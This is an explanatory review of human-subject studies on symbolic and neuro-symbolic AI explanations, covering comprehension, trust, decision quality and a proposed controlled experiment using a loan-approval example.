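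Someone also has to turn the regulations into formal rules. The paper suggests that language models could draft these rules and that symbolic methods could help check them. Using a language model brings back the risk of mistranslation, but the risk is easier to manage here than in a chatbot that translates every new question. A company can have experts review a rule once and then use it for thousands of cases.

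The most useful rules are the hardest to formalise. A program can easily check that a severity level is one of three words, but this check catches few serious mistakes. Regulators care more about whether a corrective action addresses the cause of the contamination, and the paper acknowledges that no formal method can verify that.

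## Do people understand and decide better with symbolic explanations?

An explanation can affect people in at least four ways. They may like it, trust the system more, understand the system better, or make better decisions. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and often does, so a study of one effect is weak evidence about the rest.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

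Published counts show that such tests are uncommon, but the counts vary widely. Stan and colleagues found few in their review, but they probably missed some because their list of eligible conferences included none on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish such tests.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* cites a 2025 review by Brandon Colelough and William Regli, who sorted 167 neuro-symbolic publications from 2020 to 2024 by topic. Each publication could have several topics; 28% covered explainability and 63% covered learning and inference. The 28% includes papers on explainability whether or not they tested an explanation on people.

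In 2023, Meike Nauta and co-authors examined more than 300 conference papers from across explainable AI and found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. In 2025, Ashley Suh and co-authors put the share at 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). Nauta's group looked only at papers that introduced an explanation method, while Suh's group started from every paper that matched keywords about explainability, so one in five is probably the better estimate of how often new methods are evaluated with users.

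### Programs as teachers

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, which he called "ultra-strong" learning. A program meets it if people who study what the program has learned perform better than they would after studying only the data.

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and co-authors tested how well people understand short logic programs. Participants studied a program briefly, then classified new cases without looking at it again. They were less accurate when the program was more complex or when a concept in it had an anonymous name, such as "p" instead of "parent".

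In a second experiment, participants could not work out a relation from examples alone, but they could apply the definition that a learning system called Metagol had found. This can happen with a relation like "grandparent". X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. This definition is easy to apply but hard to discover from examples that mention only X and Z.

This is good evidence that a learned program can teach people something. It is weaker evidence that the symbolic form helped, because the alternative was no definition at all, and a diagram of the same relation might have worked as well. The experiment also tested whether people learned a task, not whether they understood why a system made a particular decision.

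In a 2021 follow-up by Lun Ai and co-authors, participants learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses, some with explanations from a learned logic program. Those given explanations played significantly better than those who learned unaided when the program fell within what the researchers call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when it did not. To fall within the window, a program must be simple enough to absorb, and applying it must take less mental effort than working out the move directly.

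In 2023, Ai and colleagues taught novices merge sort, a method that sorts a list by repeatedly merging smaller sorted lists. The novices understood more when the simpler concepts came first, and explanations helped them improve their strategies. So a correct program can help or hinder, depending on what the learner already knows. Like the 2018 experiments, these studies compared a learned program with no program, so they did not test whether another form of explanation would work as well.

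### Length, names and layout

In 2019, Isaac Lage and co-authors asked people to apply rules about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They took more time with longer sets of rules, and especially with rules that introduced new intermediate concepts, but their accuracy changed much less.

The number of concepts in an explanation matters for hybrids because their explanations depend on intermediate concepts. Vikram Ramaswamy and co-authors reported in 2023 that explanations of image classifiers became much less useful to people once they contained more than about 32 concepts. Some methods for finding minimal sets of concepts start with 150 to 300, well above that number.

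The same logical content can also be easier or harder to read depending on how it is written. Stan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Serena Booth and co-authors, who rewrote logical explanations in equivalent forms. Subject matter, formula size and the use of negation all affected comprehension, but the formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability did not predict it well. Because equivalent formulas convey the same information, the experiment isolates the effect of form unusually well.

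Layout and vocabulary matter too. Johan Huysmans and co-authors found in 2011 that business students answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently from decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid, than from trees or written rules. In 2021, Roberto Confalonieri and co-authors modified TREPAN to favour more general concepts, using an ontology, when extracting a tree from a network. People understood these trees significantly better than ordinary TREPAN trees. The two kinds of tree could contain different tests, so the choice of tests may have contributed to the gain, as well as the familiar vocabulary.

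People do not necessarily prefer the explanations that are quickest to use. In 2020, Johannes Fürnkranz and co-authors collected about 3,000 judgements on which of two rules was more plausible. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. An extra condition may make a rule sound better supported, much as people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, which is a known bias. Stan and colleagues cite a review in which Tomáš Kliegr and co-authors describe twenty biases that can distort how people read rules. A bank that chose its explanations by asking applicants which sounded most convincing could therefore end up with rules that take longer to apply.

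### Checking a formal specification

Engineers often argue that people can check what a robot will do by reading its formal specification. Ho Chit Siu and co-authors tested this in 2023 with 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it win a game of capture the flag on a grid. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities must behave over time.

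This is difficult because the reader has to notice what the specification leaves out. Suppose a specification requires the agent to stay two squares away from its opponent during steps 0 to 20, and to reach the flag by step 30. Each requirement sounds sensible, but neither protects the agent from its opponent after step 20.

Siu and co-authors presented the constraints as formulas, in English and as decision trees. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, and accuracy was poor with all three formats, so more natural wording evidently was not enough. Participants tended to accept specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

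In 2024, Isabelle Hurley, Siu and co-authors tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through examples themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, and the groups with active learning did not differ significantly from the group without it.

These are probably the most worrying results for symbolic explanation, because the specifications were correct descriptions and people used them for their intended purpose. But neither study shows that another kind of explanation would have worked better. People might do just as badly after watching recordings of the agent, which could easily leave out the one dangerous situation.

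### Rules compared with feature scores

In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and co-authors introduced "anchors", rules that almost guarantee a model's answer. An anchor is close to the probable version of a sufficient reason. For the bank, it might be "if repayments exceed 40% of income, the system refuses at least 95% of the time". In a test with 26 students, those who saw anchors predicted a model's answers on new cases more precisely and with less effort than those who saw feature scores or no explanation.

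That seems to favour symbolic explanations, but participants could decline to predict when they were unsure. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, which makes it easier to know when to decline. This is an advantage, but it differs from understanding how the model behaves in general.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran a stricter test in 2020. They required participants to predict the model's answer in every case, and they balanced the cases so that nobody could do well by assuming the model was right. They compared anchors, LIME's feature scores and three other kinds of explanation, including prototypes. LIME helped people predict the model's answers on tabular data, and prototypes helped them predict how an answer would change when the input changed. Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from anchors. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped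 them.

Both experiments hold the model's accuracy constant when they compare anchors with scores, so accuracy cannot explain any difference between the two forms. Their results differ on which form is better, and one likely reason is that the experiments had different rules for making predictions.

Users also need more than the ability to predict what a model will do. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and co-authors compared rules, examples and no explanation in a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both rules and examples made people more likely to follow its advice, even when the advice was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

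### Trust and missed mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors found a similar conflict in the largest experiment that Stan and colleagues discuss. They asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Only some participants could see how their model worked, but all the models gave identical predictions. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. However, transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

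The experiment separates the effect of transparency from that of accuracy, but its model was a weighted sum, not a set of logical rules. The result may not carry over unchanged to rules, which could draw attention to an unusual case more effectively than a weighted sum or make a wrong answer look well founded.

In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and co-authors tested a system closer to a hybrid with 116 dermatologists. A network identified named features of a skin lesion, and the system used them to decide whether the lesion was a melanoma. Dermatologists trusted this system more than an AI that gave only a diagnosis, and they were more confident in their own answers, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. All participants went through the conditions in the same order, so familiarity could also have raised their confidence. The explanation combined named features with highlighted regions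 of the image, so the effects can't be attributed to the named features alone.

Adding an AI adviser does not guarantee better decisions. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* discusses a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Losses were more likely when the task was to decide rather than to create something, and when the AI was better than the person. These results cover human-AI teams in general, but they suggest a useful standard for hybrid systems. A doctor with an explanation should do better than the same doctor without it, and preferably better than the system alone.

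### A "human-aligned" score without humans

Recent papers on hybrids still use other measures instead of testing with people. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a clinical system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The system gives ordinary machine-learning models extra information from SNOMED CT, a large ontology of medical terms. A language model then writes an explanation from the SHAP scores, the ontology, a table of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes.

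The paper reports that these narratives scored 0.807 on "human-aligned" criteria, compared with 0.558 for a text version of the SHAP scores. A second language model, rather than clinicians or other participants, did all the scoring.

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
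| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narrative scored higher mainly because the judge considered it more useful and easier to make sense of, and almost none of its advantage came from faithfulness. A fluent text could earn those higher ratings whatever the system had computed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated each narrative 30 times from the same patient data, so the spread in the scores reflects differences between runs, not between patients.

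The comparison does not isolate the effect of symbols either. The narrative was generated with patient notes and clinical thresholds that the SHAP text lacked, and with a prompt to relate the findings to the patient's risk of death. The prediction models also received part of the ontology, encoded as 32 numbers per hospital admission. The SHAP explanation merged these into a single unnamed factor because nobody could translate the separate numbers back into medical terms, so users could not read the symbolic knowledge they carried.

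Adding the ontology improved prediction. The chance that a model ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rose from 71–74% to 74–77%. If doctors had compared the whole new system with the old one, they might have preferred the new one for its accuracy alone.

The language model also made errors that would matter to a clinician, sometimes adding information that was not in its input. In some runs, an earlier, smaller model produced the false statement that a patient was receiving two heart drugs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the narratives to supplement SHAP, and they plan to survey clinicians. The survey would measure clinicians' opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations improve their decisions.

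The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which Sujeong Hur and co-authors gave 63 doctors a system's advice about ordering blood before surgery, and measured how far each doctor moved from their first estimate towards the system's. A doctor who first says 2 units, sees advice of 6 and settles on 4 has moved halfway, which scores 0.5. The average was 0.50 with advice alone, 0.61 with SHAP plots added, and 0.73 with both SHAP plots and a clinical explanation in words. The clinical explanation clearly influenced the doctors, but moving towards the advice is an improvement only when the advice is better than the first estimate. The explanation also added medical information, so fluent wording was not the only difference.

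### A fair comparison

Researchers could use the bank's hybrid to test whether the symbolic form itself helps. Participants would decide whether to approve each of 40 past applications, with advice from the system. The advice would be right for 32 of the applications, judging by whether the borrower later repaid. Everyone would receive the same advice, so its accuracy and individual mistakes would be the same for all participants.

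Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. For the refused applicant who earns 2,000 and repays 900, they would see:

- **Symbolic:** "Refuse. Repayments are 45% of income, and the limit is 40%."
- **Attribution:** "Refuse. Income −0.5, repayments −0.5, missed payments 0."
- **No explanation:** "Refuse."

The scores are the Shapley values for the rule list, relative to an applicant who earns 3,000, repays 600 and has missed no payments. Changing only income or only repayments doesn't affect the approval, but changing both reverses it, so the two factors share the effect equally.

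All three groups should also see the figures that the system read from the form. Otherwise, only the symbolic group could notice that the scanner had misread 900 as 400, and its advantage might come from seeing the figures, which can be displayed without a rule. The symbolic text, unlike the scores, also includes the 40% limit. A fourth group could see the scores together with the limit, to test whether the limit alone accounts for any advantage. A fixed template should produce all the explanations, at similar length, so that no group gets more fluent prose.

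The experiment would need separate measures for the four effects:

| Effect | Measure |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation people choose after trying all of them at the end |
| Trust | How reliable they think the system is, before learning which advice was wrong |
| Understanding | How often they predict the system's answer for new applicants, with no explanation in view |
| Decision quality | How often their own decisions are right, counted separately for right and wrong advice |

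The separate counts in the last row matter because the total doesn't show which advice people followed. Someone who follows all the advice gets 32 decisions right, and so does someone who follows 26 of the 32 good pieces of advice and rejects 6 of the 8 bad ones. If an explanation led the second person to follow all the advice, the total would stay the same, but the bank would lose its check on the system's mistakes.

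This experiment compares different explanations of a single system. To compare the hybrid with an ordinary neural network, researchers would need to use applications on which both give the same advice, because two systems with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

Such a study would also need more people than many of the existing studies had. In Siu's experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 63 people per group, or 189 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 people per group.
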